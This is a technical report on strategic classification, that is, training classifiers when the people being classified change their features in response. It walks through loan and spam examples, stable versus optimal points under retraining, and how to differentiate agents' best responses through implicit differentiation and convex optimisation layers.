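# Training classifiers by differentiating through the responses of the people they classify

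## What goes wrong when people respond to a classifier, and what is the learning problem?

Strategic classification is the problem of learning a classifier when the people it classifies change their features, at a cost, to get the outcome they want. A classifier is a rule that turns measurements of a case, called features, into a decision such as accept or reject. Engineers normally fit the rule to past cases with known correct answers, called labels, and assume that future cases will come from the same distribution. That assumption can fail when the rule decides who gets a loan, a job or a university place, because people who know the rule have a reason to alter what it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, so an admissions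 office might want to use it, but parents who find out can buy an attic full of unread books. Policymakers call this pattern Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

Loan approval is the usual example. Levanon and Rosenfeld's *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes a bank that trains a classifier to predict which applicants will repay and wants to approve only those. Applicants want approval whether or not they will repay, so they adjust their applications to fit the rule. In Kenya, phone apps already score loan applicants by how they use their phones, and one 2018 estimate found that 27% of adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), researchers working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi built an app that mimics these lending apps, gave it to 1,557 people,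 and paid them based on how they used their phones.

The people being classified, whom the literature calls agents or users, change their features but not their true qualifications. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) gives repaying a loan and succeeding in college as examples of such qualifications. Applicants who actually became more creditworthy would pose a different problem, called learning with improvements, which *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) traces to work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in 2020.

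Hardt and colleagues assume that agents know the classifier's rule exactly. They reject keeping the rule secret as a solution because information leaks and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. In some applications, regulation also requires openness.

### Leader and follower

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, studied email spam, where senders rewrite their messages to get past a provider's filter. They modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before choosing their own. The learner, here the email provider, leads by publishing a classifier, and the senders follow. In an earlier model of theirs, both sides moved at once, but that requires the senders to know nothing about the filter, and senders can probe a filter. The 2011 model also does not assume that the senders'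 gain is always the provider's loss. A fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of a high spam recognition rate, and a learner who assumes that it is will often be too pessimistic.

Most later work uses Hardt and colleagues' version of the game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. A second player, Contestant, knows the classifier and the cost of changing features, and decides how to change the features of each case. Jury's payoff is the probability of a correct decision after the change. Contestant's payoff is the average decision minus the average cost. Brückner and Scheffer had defined the equilibrium on the training sample, whereas Hardt and colleagues defined it on the underlying population, so they also had to prove that a rule learned from a sample would hold up on new people.

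In symbols, an agent has a feature vector x and a label y, which is +1 for someone who would repay and −1 for someone who would not. A classifier h assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). An agent wins a gain u from acceptance and pays a cost c(x, x′) to change features from x to x′. The best response is the feature vector that maximises gain minus cost:

Δ(x) = argmax over x′ of [ u · 1{h(x′) = +1} − c(x, x′) ]

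The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement inside the braces is true and 0 otherwise. An agent whom the rule already accepts gains nothing by moving, so it stays put. An agent whom the rule rejects moves to the accepted feature vector with the lowest cost of reaching it, provided that cost is below u. Hardt and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent stays put.

When cost depends only on distance, a single number describes how far an agent is willing to move. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, write the cost as a non-decreasing function φ of the distance between x and x′, and take the largest distance r for which φ(r) is at most u. This distance is the agent's reach. If cost equals distance, the reach is u. If cost is the square of distance, the reach is √u. If cost is ln(1 + distance), which grows more slowly as distance increases,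 the reach is eᵘ − 1.

The original papers often use 2 where this report uses u. Hardt and colleagues use the decision itself as the payoff, so an agent who goes from −1 to +1 gains 2 and will accept any cost below 2. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) describes the same agent as gaining 1 and incurring half the cost. Halving both the gain and the cost changes nobody's choice, and under distance cost the reach is 2 either way.

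### The best response to a linear rule

A linear classifier computes a score s(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights and b a constant called the bias, and accepts when the score is at least zero. The points with score zero form its boundary: a line in two dimensions, a flat plane in three. Suppose that cost is ordinary straight-line distance and that an agent's score is negative. A move from x to x′ raises the score by w·(x′ − x), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that rise is at most ‖w‖ · ‖x′ − x‖, where ‖·‖ denotes length. To lift the score to zero, the agent must therefore travel at least

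d(x) = −s(x) / ‖w‖

and can do it in exactly that distance by heading straight along w, to the point x + d(x) · w/‖w‖. This point is the projection of x onto the boundary. Going any further costs more and wins nothing. So an agent with d(x) below r lands exactly on the boundary, and everyone else stays where they were. A squared distance cost leads to the same projection, with a different reach.

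The effective classifier, h(Δ(x)), maps an agent's original features to the decision they receive after responding. Under the best-response formula, it accepts every agent whose original score is above −r‖w‖. Its boundary is parallel to the published one and lies a distance r inside the region that the published rule rejects, so a bank that publishes a linear rule in effect applies a more lenient one.

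The learner can correct for these responses by publishing a stricter rule, with bias b − r‖w‖ in place of b. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that, for each agent, the stricter rule applied to the features after responding gives the same decision as the original rule applied to the features before. (For agents exactly at the limit of their reach, this depends on how ties are broken.) In this setting, responses that the learner can foresee therefore do not reduce accuracy. If the original rule misclassifies 12% of agents when they do not respond, the stricter rule also misclassifies 12% when they do. The learner needs to know how far each agent could raise their score, but not the cost function. With curved boundaries, agents move in different directions, and *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that some decision boundaries become impossible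 to produce.

### Five applicants

Five loan applicants each have a single feature, a credit score, and the bank accepts anyone at or above a threshold. Their scores are 0.2, 0.9, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.6. The first three would default and the last two would repay. Each gains 1 from a loan and loses 1 for every point they raise their score, so each has a reach of 1, the most they would raise their score to get a loan.

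| Original score | Label | Threshold 1.6, nobody responds | Threshold 1.6, after responses | Threshold 2.6, after responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | reject | reject | reject |
| 0.9 | −1 | reject | accept, pays 0.7 | reject |
| 1.4 | −1 | reject | accept, pays 0.2 | reject |
| 1.8 | +1 | accept | accept | accept, pays 0.8 |
| 2.6 | +1 | accept | accept | accept |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 60% | 100% |

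A bank that trained on the original data as if nobody would respond could choose a threshold of 1.6. A classifier trained this way is called a blind baseline. Once the bank publishes its threshold, the applicants at 0.9 and 1.4 raise their scores to 1.6 and get loans they will not repay. With a threshold of 2.6, the bank classifies everyone correctly again. The applicant at 1.4 no longer raises their score, because doing so would cost 1.2 and the loan is worth only 1.

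The creditworthy applicant at 1.8 got the loan without spending anything under the lower threshold, but must now spend 0.8 to look better. This spending gives the bank no new information. A threshold of 2.5 would be just as accurate and would cost this applicant 0.7, so accuracy alone is not enough to choose between the two thresholds. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also warn, alongside their proof, that a rule of similar accuracy may impose a smaller cost on the people it classifies.

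The repair also depends on every applicant being able to move the same distance. Suppose the applicant at 1.4 can move 1.5 and the applicant at 1.8 only 0.5, perhaps because the first has richer relatives. The first can then get to 2.9 and the second to 2.3, so no threshold accepts the second, who would repay, while rejecting the first, who would not. The bank can classify at most four of the five applicants correctly.

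How much a classifier loses in practice by ignoring people's responses depends on how much people actually respond. Hardt and colleagues tested this on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, half of them spam. They simulated spammers who responded optimally to each classifier, and deliberately gave their own algorithm the wrong cost function. It still beat a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier that ignores responses, even when there was little gaming. However, apart from the errors in the cost function, the simulated spammers behaved as the algorithm assumes.

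Brückner and Scheffer instead used real changes in email over time. They trained spam filters on the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on everything that came later. On three collections, the filters that anticipated a response generally did better than the ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered only a few months, most methods performed about the same, and Brückner and Scheffer attributed this to the mail having had little time to change. The spammers were not responding to the filters in the experiment, so the results support planning for an adaptive sender in general more than they support any exact model of the response.

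### The training problem

The quantity to make small is the strategic risk, which is the probability that the decision is wrong after the agent has responded, or P[h(Δ(x)) ≠ y]. Strategic accuracy is one minus this. The learner cannot compute the risk for the whole population and minimises its average over m training examples instead. For a linear rule the task reads:

choose w and b to minimise (1/m) · Σᵢ L(s(xᵢ*), yᵢ)

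where, for every i, xᵢ* is a maximiser over x′ of [ u · 1{s(x′) ≥ 0} − c(xᵢ, x′) ]

Here L is the loss, which measures how bad a score is given the true label. If L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the first line is the strategic error on the training set. An optimisation problem that contains the solution of another is called a bilevel program. The learner's choice of w and b is the outer problem, and the agents' choice of features is the inner problem. The labels yᵢ stay fixed, while the features xᵢ* change every time the learner tries a new w. If an agent has several equally good responses, the learner needs a rule for which one to expect, and Brückner and Scheffer have the learner plan for the one that is worst for it.

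Bilevel programs are hard in general. Brückner and Scheffer note that even the simplest kind, with only linear objectives and constraints, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Hardt and colleagues proved that even closely approximating the best achievable strategic accuracy is NP-hard for general costs, including costs that obey the triangle inequality, as ordinary distances do. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find even a local optimum, a classifier that no small change improves, unless P = PLS, which would make a large family of local search problems easy. The proofs of both results on strategic classification use specially constructed finite populations, and they do not rule out a learner doing well with a linear rule and distance costs. Some problems with special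 structure can be solved with a guarantee. In *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026) find the best possible solution to a version where both sides minimise squared errors.

The usual way to fit a classifier is gradient descent. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the parameters, here w and b, and it points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The learner takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the loss stops falling. Software computes the gradient automatically by applying the chain rule through every operation between the parameters and the loss, which is why the method scales to models with many parameters. Gradient descent finds a good direction only where the loss has a nonzero gradient.

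The error rate has no useful gradient. In the example of the five applicants, the strategic error is 40% for every threshold from 1.2 up to 1.9, where it drops to 20%, and it drops to zero at 2.4. Between these drops, a small change in the threshold doesn't change the error, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show that a higher threshold would be better. Learners therefore minimise a surrogate loss, which replaces the error rate with a function that has useful gradients. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·s), is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and grows steadily as the score moves the wrong way. It is never below the error it replaces. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·s)), is a smooth curve of similar shape that approaches zero as the score moves further to the correct side.

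Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld caution that minimising a surrogate on the original data and then shifting the bias does not guarantee a good strategic classifier, because the minimiser of the surrogate need not be the rule with the fewest errors. But their proposition holds for any linear rule, so the shifted rule has the same error rate after people respond as the original rule had before. With a linear rule and one known reach for everybody, a bank could therefore train as usual and then shift the boundary. Methods that put the response inside training have more to offer when the reach varies between agents, when the learner also cares about the burden on applicants, or when the boundary is curved. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) explains that with a curved boundary the best response generally has to be approximated.

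Training through an agent's response requires applying the chain rule to xᵢ*, the solution of the agent's own maximisation. If the agent is well within reach of a linear boundary, the projection formula gives xᵢ* as a smooth function of w and b. But when the boundary is at the limit of the agent's reach, a tiny change in w can switch the agent from staying put to moving the full distance r, so the response has no derivative there.

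## What does training miss if it treats people's responses as fixed?

A bank that finds applicants adapting to its classifier can collect new data and train again. In the example of the five loan applicants, a threshold of 1.6 led two future defaulters to raise their scores to 1.6. The bank now has defaulters at 0.2, 1.6 and 1.6 and repayers at 1.8 and 2.6, so it sets a new threshold of 1.7, halfway between the two groups. The same two applicants then raise their scores to 1.7. The bank tries 1.75, then 1.775, and gets closer to 1.8 without reaching it. Each threshold perfectly classifies the data the bank has just collected, but accuracy returns to 60% after each deployment. The bank never reaches the accurate threshold of 2.5 because it calculates each new threshold as if applicants' scores will stay the same.

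### The direct and the indirect derivative

Write θ for the classifier's parameters, z′(θ) for the features that an agent presents after responding to them, and L(θ, z′) for the loss. A change in θ affects the loss by two routes, and the chain rule adds them up:

dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂z′) · (dz′/dθ)

*Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* calls the term ∂L/∂θ the direct derivative. It measures how the loss changes when the classifier changes and everybody's features stay fixed. Ordinary training software computes this term. The product on the right, the indirect derivative, is how much the loss changes as the features move, multiplied by how far the features move when θ changes. The sum is the total derivative, called the hypergradient in the literature on bilevel programs.

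Repeated retraining uses only the direct derivative, whether the learner fits a new model to the latest data until ∂L/∂θ is zero on them or takes one gradient step on each new batch. Newer data don't supply the indirect derivative, because they reflect people's responses to the current classifier, and the indirect derivative depends on how those responses would change if the classifier changed. To get the indirect derivative, the learner needs either a response model it can differentiate or an estimate from deploying several classifiers.

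### A worked example

Suppose each agent has a single feature z and the learner puts a weight θ on it. An agent who presents z′ has utility θz′ − (z′ − z)²/(2e), where the second term is the effort of moving from z to z′, so a larger e makes the feature easier to change. The agents' response is smooth because they benefit from any increase in their score, whereas the loan applicants only wanted to pass a threshold. Setting the derivative of the utility with respect to z′ to zero gives θ − (z′ − z)/e = 0, so z′ = z + eθ.

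The learner's loss is θ²/2 − z′θ. The first term grows with the size of the weight θ, and the second lowers the loss as the agent's score z′θ rises. Suppose the mean of z is 1 and e is 0.25. After agents respond, their mean feature is 1 + 0.25θ.

With the features held fixed, the best θ is the mean of z′. A learner who trains on the original data therefore chooses 1. Agents respond and the mean rises to 1.25, so the learner retrains and chooses 1.25, then 1.3125, and so on. Retraining converges to θ = 4/3, the solution of θ = 1 + 0.25θ. A learner who allows for the response includes it in the loss before minimising. The average loss is then θ²/2 − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ, which is smallest at θ = 2.

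The average direct derivative is θ − (1 + 0.25θ) = 0.75θ − 1. The indirect derivative is −θ · 0.25.

| Weight θ | How the learner gets there | Direct derivative | Indirect derivative | Total derivative | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trains on the original data | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.750 |
| 4/3 | retrains until nothing changes | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.889 |
| 2 | minimises the loss with responses included | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.000 |

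Retraining stops at a weight of 4/3, where the direct derivative is zero. The indirect derivative there is still −1/3, because a larger weight would lead agents to raise their features further, which would lower the loss. At 2, the learner accepts a weight that is too large for the data it sees because a smaller weight would bring worse data. The agents' movement helps the learner in this example but hurts the bank in the loan example, where the bank needs a stricter threshold than the one that best fits its latest data.

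### Stable and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the two end points their names. They call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts, and they write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the learner has deployed θ. A stable point θs is a classifier that is best for the data it has caused. An optimal point θo is a classifier that is best once its effect on the data is counted:

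θs minimises, over θ, the average of L(θ, z) for z drawn from D(θs)

θo minimises, over θ, the average of L(θ, z) for z drawn from D(θ)

In the worked example, θs is 4/3 and θo is 2. In strategic classification, which is a special case, the optimal point is the leader's best move in the Stackelberg game.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. A feature X is +1 or −1, the chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, and the forecast is 1/2 + θX. Under squared error, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and X = +1. The stable forecast is 77%, and heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is 90%, and heads comes up 80% of the time. The optimal forecast is 10 percentage points too high, but its expected squared error is lower (0.170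 against 0.179) because the higher forecast makes the coin easier to predict.

A learner can check whether its classifier is stable by retraining once on the data that the classifier has caused and seeing whether the classifier changes. Checking whether the classifier is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, because the learner would have to compare it with every alternative, each on the data that the alternative would cause.

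Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when θ moves by one unit, measured by the average distance between matched points. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and the strong convexity γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards in θ. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two starting classifiers by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is below γ/β. In the worked example, γ and β are 1 and ε equals e, which is 1/4, so each round divides the distance to the stable point, 4/3, by four.

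Each condition is necessary for the guarantee. For example, suppose the loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y always equals εθ. This loss is convex but does not curve upward, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Retraining can also fail to settle when the response jumps. If the outcome is 0 when θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, a learner who minimises squared error alternates between 0 and 1, and no stable point exists.

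When ε exceeds γ/β, finding a single stable classifier can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by letting the learner pick at random among the models it has trained so far. If the training algorithm has no regret, meaning that its average loss is eventually no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight, the random mixture is stable however people respond, though not necessarily optimal.

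Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between stable and optimal points. If the loss changes by at most Lz when the data move by one unit, every stable point lies within 2·Lz·ε/γ of every optimal point. In the worked example, with θ restricted to values from 0 to 2, Lz is 2 and the bound is 1, while the true distance is 2/3. The bound grows with the range of θ and can become too loose to be useful.

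Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show that a stable point can be the worst possible choice. Setting the mean of z to 0 and e to 0.75 in the worked example gives a version of their construction. The average loss is then −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, but retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 each round and so converges to 0. For this family of losses, retraining converges to the worst point whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, a range in which Perdomo and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence.

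### The credit-scoring experiment

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a Kaggle credit-scoring dataset of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, with ten features each. The learner trained a logistic regression to predict default. Simulated applicants tried to lower their predicted risk by changing how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. Their gain was linear and their cost quadratic, as in the worked example, so each applicant moved these three features from x to x − εθ. Labels stayed the same, and applicants started from their original features in every round.

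The learner added a penalty to the loss that set γ to 1000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem covered only values of ε below about 0.027, and 0.01 was the only value tried in that range. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. Single gradient steps also converged for small ε, though more slowly, even though none of the values met the theory's stricter condition for this method. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary on real features. In a version with only two features, where the researchers could plot the whole loss surface, retraining ended near the optimal point when ε was small and oscillated when it was large.

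In this simulation, every applicant shifts by the same amount, including those whom the bank would approve anyway. Experiments in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* show that this kind of response moves some people further than necessary and leaves out others who could have won acceptance. The simulation's results are therefore weaker evidence about people who face a yes-or-no decision. For such decisions, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that stable points no longer exist if any positive fraction of people, chosen at random, do not respond.

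### Who moves first?

The total derivative is the right one when the learner leads, meaning that the classifier stays in place long enough for agents to respond to it. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that this order is an assumption, and that who leads depends on who adapts faster.

Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If the provider changes its filter every few months, the spammers' best plan is to beat the current filter. If the provider retrains every couple of hours, most of the week's spam will go through a new filter, so the spammers should choose the emails that lead to the most favourable one. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions and with a large enough difference in speed, a slow learner can reach the equilibrium in which it leads, while a fast one ends up at the equilibrium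 in which the agents lead. The agents have already chosen their features when the fast learner trains, so its indirect derivative is zero and it needs only ordinary gradient descent. The agents have to anticipate its response instead.

Both sides can gain when the agents lead and the learner follows. In one model, the learner fits a linear regression and agents can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted outcome. When B is 2 and the true coefficients have length 1, the learner's loss above the unavoidable noise is 0.40 if it leads and 0.25 if the agents lead. The agents raise their average prediction by 0.4 if they follow and 0.5 if they lead, and they move a distance of 2 if they follow and 1 if they lead. They move less when they lead because the learner would put less weight on features that had moved too far. The result depends on the regression having no constant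 term. With one, the learner could subtract a shift that all agents share, and its loss above the noise would be zero in either order.

Zrnic and colleagues also simulated logistic regression on 100 data points over 50,000 rounds, with 200 updates by the faster side in each round. With B = 2, both sides did better when the agents led if positive cases made up 10% or 50% of the data. When positive cases made up 90%, or when B was 1, the result was the same whichever side led.

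In the worked example, if the agents led, each would raise their feature by 1, and the learner would respond with θ = 2. The learner's loss would be −2, compared with −1 when it leads, and the agents' average payoff would be 2, compared with 2.5 when the learner leads, so each side would do better if the other led. The agents can lead only if they act as a group, since one person among thousands cannot shift the data the learner trains on. Zrnic and colleagues model the population as a single player and give the real-world example of ride-share drivers who log off together to trigger higher fares. Applicants who don't know each other are more likely to respond to whatever rule is in force, and a learner that keeps retraining against them ends up at the stable point.

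### When is it safe to ignore the indirect derivative?

The indirect derivative is a product, so it is small if either factor is small. One factor is how strongly people respond, which is e in the worked example. There, the extra loss from stopping at the stable point is e²/(2(1 − e)²(1 − 2e)). At e = 0.05 this is 0.0015, compared with a best loss of −0.556. At e = 0.45 the loss is −1.65 at the stable point and −5 at the optimal point.

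The other factor is how much the loss changes when the data move, and it can be zero even if people respond strongly. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) models the average outcome as αf* + βh, where f* is a part that the learner does not influence, h is the deployed prediction and β now measures the strength of the feedback. Under squared error, the stable prediction is αf*/(1 − β), which equals the average outcome it produces. If the noise in the outcome does not depend on the prediction, no other prediction does better, so the stable point is also optimal. The coin is different because its noise shrinks as the forecast becomes more extreme.

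Strong feedback can still keep retraining from reaching a stable point. In Hardt's model, retraining converges only if β lies between −1 and 1. Adding a penalty δh² to the loss makes retraining converge whenever δ is greater than |β| − 1, but the limit, αf*/(1 + δ − β), is generally not the stable prediction for the original loss. As long as the feedback stays constant, the learner can work out β from two consecutive rounds of retraining and use it to calculate the original stable point.

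Miller and colleagues compared methods that ignore the response with methods that estimate it. In a simulated regression where the prediction shifted the outcome, ignoring the response did almost no harm at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 100 the methods that ignored it made no progress. On the credit-scoring simulator, the methods that estimated the response were clearly more accurate even at ε = 0.0001. A response that weak should leave the stable and optimal points close together unless γ is also very small, so some of the difference may come from how quickly each method learned. At ε = 100, one of the two methods that estimate the response lost only a little accuracy, while the other failed despite extensive tuning.

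## How can the solution of an agent's problem be differentiated?

In the worked example, the factor dz′/dθ in the indirect derivative came from a formula for the agents' response. Most agents' problems don't have such a formula, so a numerical solver finds the response by improving a first guess step by step. Implicit differentiation computes dz′/dθ from the equations that the response satisfies, regardless of the steps the solver took.

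Below, x stands for an agent's original features and z for the features the agent presents, so the response in the worked example is z = x + eθ.

### The implicit function theorem

Let g(z, θ) be the agent's cost minus gain, which the agent minimises over z. If nothing restricts the choice of z, the slope of g is zero at the response:

∂g/∂z = 0

This equation must still hold after θ changes. A small change dθ alters the slope by M dθ, where M = ∂²g/∂θ∂z. A small move dz alters it by H dz, where H = ∂²g/∂z² is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The two effects have to cancel, so H dz + M dθ = 0, and therefore

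dz/dθ = −H⁻¹M

The implicit function theorem states when this step is legitimate. If g has continuous second derivatives and H is invertible at the solution, then for θ close to its current value there is exactly one continuous path of solutions through that point, and the formula gives its slope. Zucchet and Sacramento (2022), in *Beyond backpropagation*, trace the modern theorem to lectures that the mathematician Ulisse Dini gave in Pisa in 1877–78. Putting the formula into the chain rule gives the total derivative:

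dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ − (∂L/∂z) H⁻¹M

In the worked example, g is (z − x)²/(2e) − θz. With e = 0.25, H is 1/e = 4 and M is −1, so dz/dθ is 1/4, which agrees with the formula z = x + eθ.

The calculation uses only the equation and its solution, so the solver can be any program, including closed-source commercial software. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (2021) presents general software for this calculation. The user writes a function that equals zero at the solution, or a step that leaves the solution unchanged, and the software computes the solution's derivatives.

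### Solving one system instead of many

The matrix dz/dθ, called the Jacobian, has a row for each feature and a column for each parameter. For an agent with ten features and a neural network with a million weights, it has ten million entries, and computing it column by column means solving a million linear systems. The learner has no use for the Jacobian itself, only for its product with ∂L/∂z, and can get that product by doing the multiplication in a different order. It first solves

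Hπ = (∂L/∂z)ᵀ

for a vector π with ten entries, and then computes the indirect derivative as −πᵀM. This is the adjoint method. It takes one linear system per agent, however many parameters the classifier has. Ordinary training software can compute πᵀM without ever storing M, because it is the gradient with respect to θ of the single number π·(∂g/∂z).

With ten unknowns, a computer solves the system directly in almost no time. The amount of computation matters when the inner problem is the training of a large model, which is the case most of the literature on bilevel programs covers. Zucchet and Sacramento describe how to avoid building H in that case. The conjugate gradient method finds π using only products of H with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

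### Constraints

Agents usually face constraints. For example, a debt cannot be negative, and an applicant who wants a loan has to end up on the accepting side of the boundary. The slope of g is then generally not zero at the response, so the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained problem, replace the slope equation.

Suppose an applicant with features x has decided to get accepted and looks for the nearest point on a linear boundary. The applicant minimises ½‖z − x‖² subject to w·z = b, where b is the bias from the earlier score formula with its sign reversed. The constraint gets a number ν, called its multiplier, which measures how strongly it pulls on the solution. The KKT conditions are

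z − x + νw = 0 and w·z = b

Take x = (0, 0), w = (3, 4) and b = 5, so that the bank accepts when 3z₁ + 4z₂ is at least 5. The first condition gives z = −νw. Substituting this into the second gives −25ν = 5, so ν = −0.2 and z = (0.6, 0.8). The applicant moves a distance of 1.

To find how this point moves when the bank changes w or b, differentiate both conditions with x held fixed. This gives three equations in the three unknowns dz₁, dz₂ and dν:

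dz₁ + 3dν = 0.2 dw₁

dz₂ + 4dν = 0.2 dw₂

3dz₁ + 4dz₂ = db − 0.6 dw₁ − 0.8 dw₂

Three times the first equation plus four times the second, minus the third, leaves 25dν = 1.2 dw₁ + 1.6 dw₂ − db. Substituting dν back into the first two equations gives the whole Jacobian:

| Change in | per unit of w₁ | per unit of w₂ | per unit of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.056 | −0.192 | 0.12 |
| z₂ | −0.192 | −0.056 | 0.16 |

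If the bank raises b, the applicant has to move further in the direction of w. If the bank raises w₁ from 3 to 3.1, the Jacobian estimate of the applicant's new position is (0.6056, 0.7808), and the exact projection is (0.6052, 0.7809).

The adjoint method uses the same three equations. Suppose the learner wants the derivative of the applicant's score after the response, w·z − b. The score's derivative with respect to z is (3, 4), so the learner solves the system with (3, 4, 0) on the right and gets (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this solution by the original right-hand sides gives all three indirect derivatives at once: −0.6 for w₁, −0.8 for w₂ and 1 for b. The direct derivatives, with z held fixed, are 0.6, 0.8 and −1, so every total derivative is zero. This is correct because the applicant lands exactly on the boundary wherever the bank puts it, and the score there is always zero. A loss computed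 from the score therefore gets no gradient from such an applicant. Any response layer (a convex optimisation layer that stands in for the agents' best response during training) has this difficulty.

The bank also accepts applicants beyond the boundary, so the true constraint is the inequality w·z ≥ b. Its multiplier λ cannot be negative, and the KKT conditions include the equation λ(w·z − b) = 0. Either the applicant is on the boundary, or λ is zero and the constraint does not affect the solution. The applicant at (0, 0) has λ = 0.2, so the constraint acts like the equality above. An applicant at (1, 1) has a score of 2 and λ = 0. Differentiating the KKT equation for this applicant gives 2dλ = 0, so neither λ nor z changes when the bank makes a small change to the rule.

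The system of equations is not invertible for an applicant who starts exactly at (0.6, 0.8), on the boundary with λ = 0, because the differentiated equation becomes 0 = 0. This applicant moves at the rate (0.12, 0.16) if the bank raises b slightly but does not move if the bank lowers b, so the response has a kink there and no single derivative.

Curved constraints add a term for their curvature. For example, the point of the unit disc nearest to (2, 0) is (1, 0). If (2, 0) shifts vertically by a small amount, the nearest point shifts by about half as much, but replacing the circle with its tangent line would give the full amount. Differentiating the KKT conditions produces the curvature term automatically, because the conditions contain the constraint's slope.

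### Convex optimisation layers

*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) made this calculation part of a neural network. Its layer uses the output of earlier layers to set coefficients in a quadratic program (a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints), and outputs the solution. During training, the layer solves the differentiated KKT system to pass gradients back. A layer that outputs the solution of a convex problem and can be differentiated is called a convex optimisation layer.

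The backward step takes little extra computation. Amos and Kolter's solver uses an interior-point method, which approaches the solution from inside the constraints and solves a linear system at every iteration. Most of the computation goes into factorising the system's matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size. The gradient needs essentially the same matrix as the last iteration, so the layer reuses that factorisation, and the remaining work grows only with the square of the size.

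An agent's problem is small, but a learner has to solve one for each person in the training set every time the classifier changes. Amos and Kolter therefore wrote a solver that handles many problems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It took 0.18 seconds to solve 128 random problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each, compared with 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi running on an ordinary processor. At those rates, one pass over the 18,357 people in the credit-scoring data would take 26 seconds with their solver and 11 minutes with Gurobi. Both would take somewhat less time in practice, since each person has only ten features. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit of their layer at about 1,000 variables.

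They also found such layers harder to train than ordinary ones. In a test of removing noise from signals, a layer that started from random constraints had a test error of 53.3, against 29.8 for an ordinary network. A standard method that uses a fixed, known optimisation problem had an error of 16.5, and a layer that started from that problem and adjusted it reached 14.4. A learner who already knows the form of the agents' problem also starts from a known problem, and has to learn only the classifier inside it.

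OptNet requires the user to rewrite a problem as a quadratic program by hand. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers*, removed this requirement for a much larger class of problems. They used CVXPY, a Python package in which users write convex problems much as they would on paper, and converted each problem to a cone program:

minimise cᵀy subject to b − Ay ∈ K

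K is a convex cone, a convex set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. One example is the second-order cone, the set of pairs (t, v) in which the length of v is at most t, which can be used to express a distance. An applicant's problem is then to minimise t, subject to (t, z − x) lying in the second-order cone and w·z being at least the threshold.

The layer works in three stages. An affine map (multiplication by a fixed matrix, plus a constant) turns the parameters into the data A, b and c of a cone program. A solver then solves the program, and another affine map picks out the variables the user asked for. The gradient passes back through the stages in reverse order. Each affine map requires multiplying by a transposed matrix, and the solver stage requires solving one linear system, which comes from the conditions for an optimal solution.

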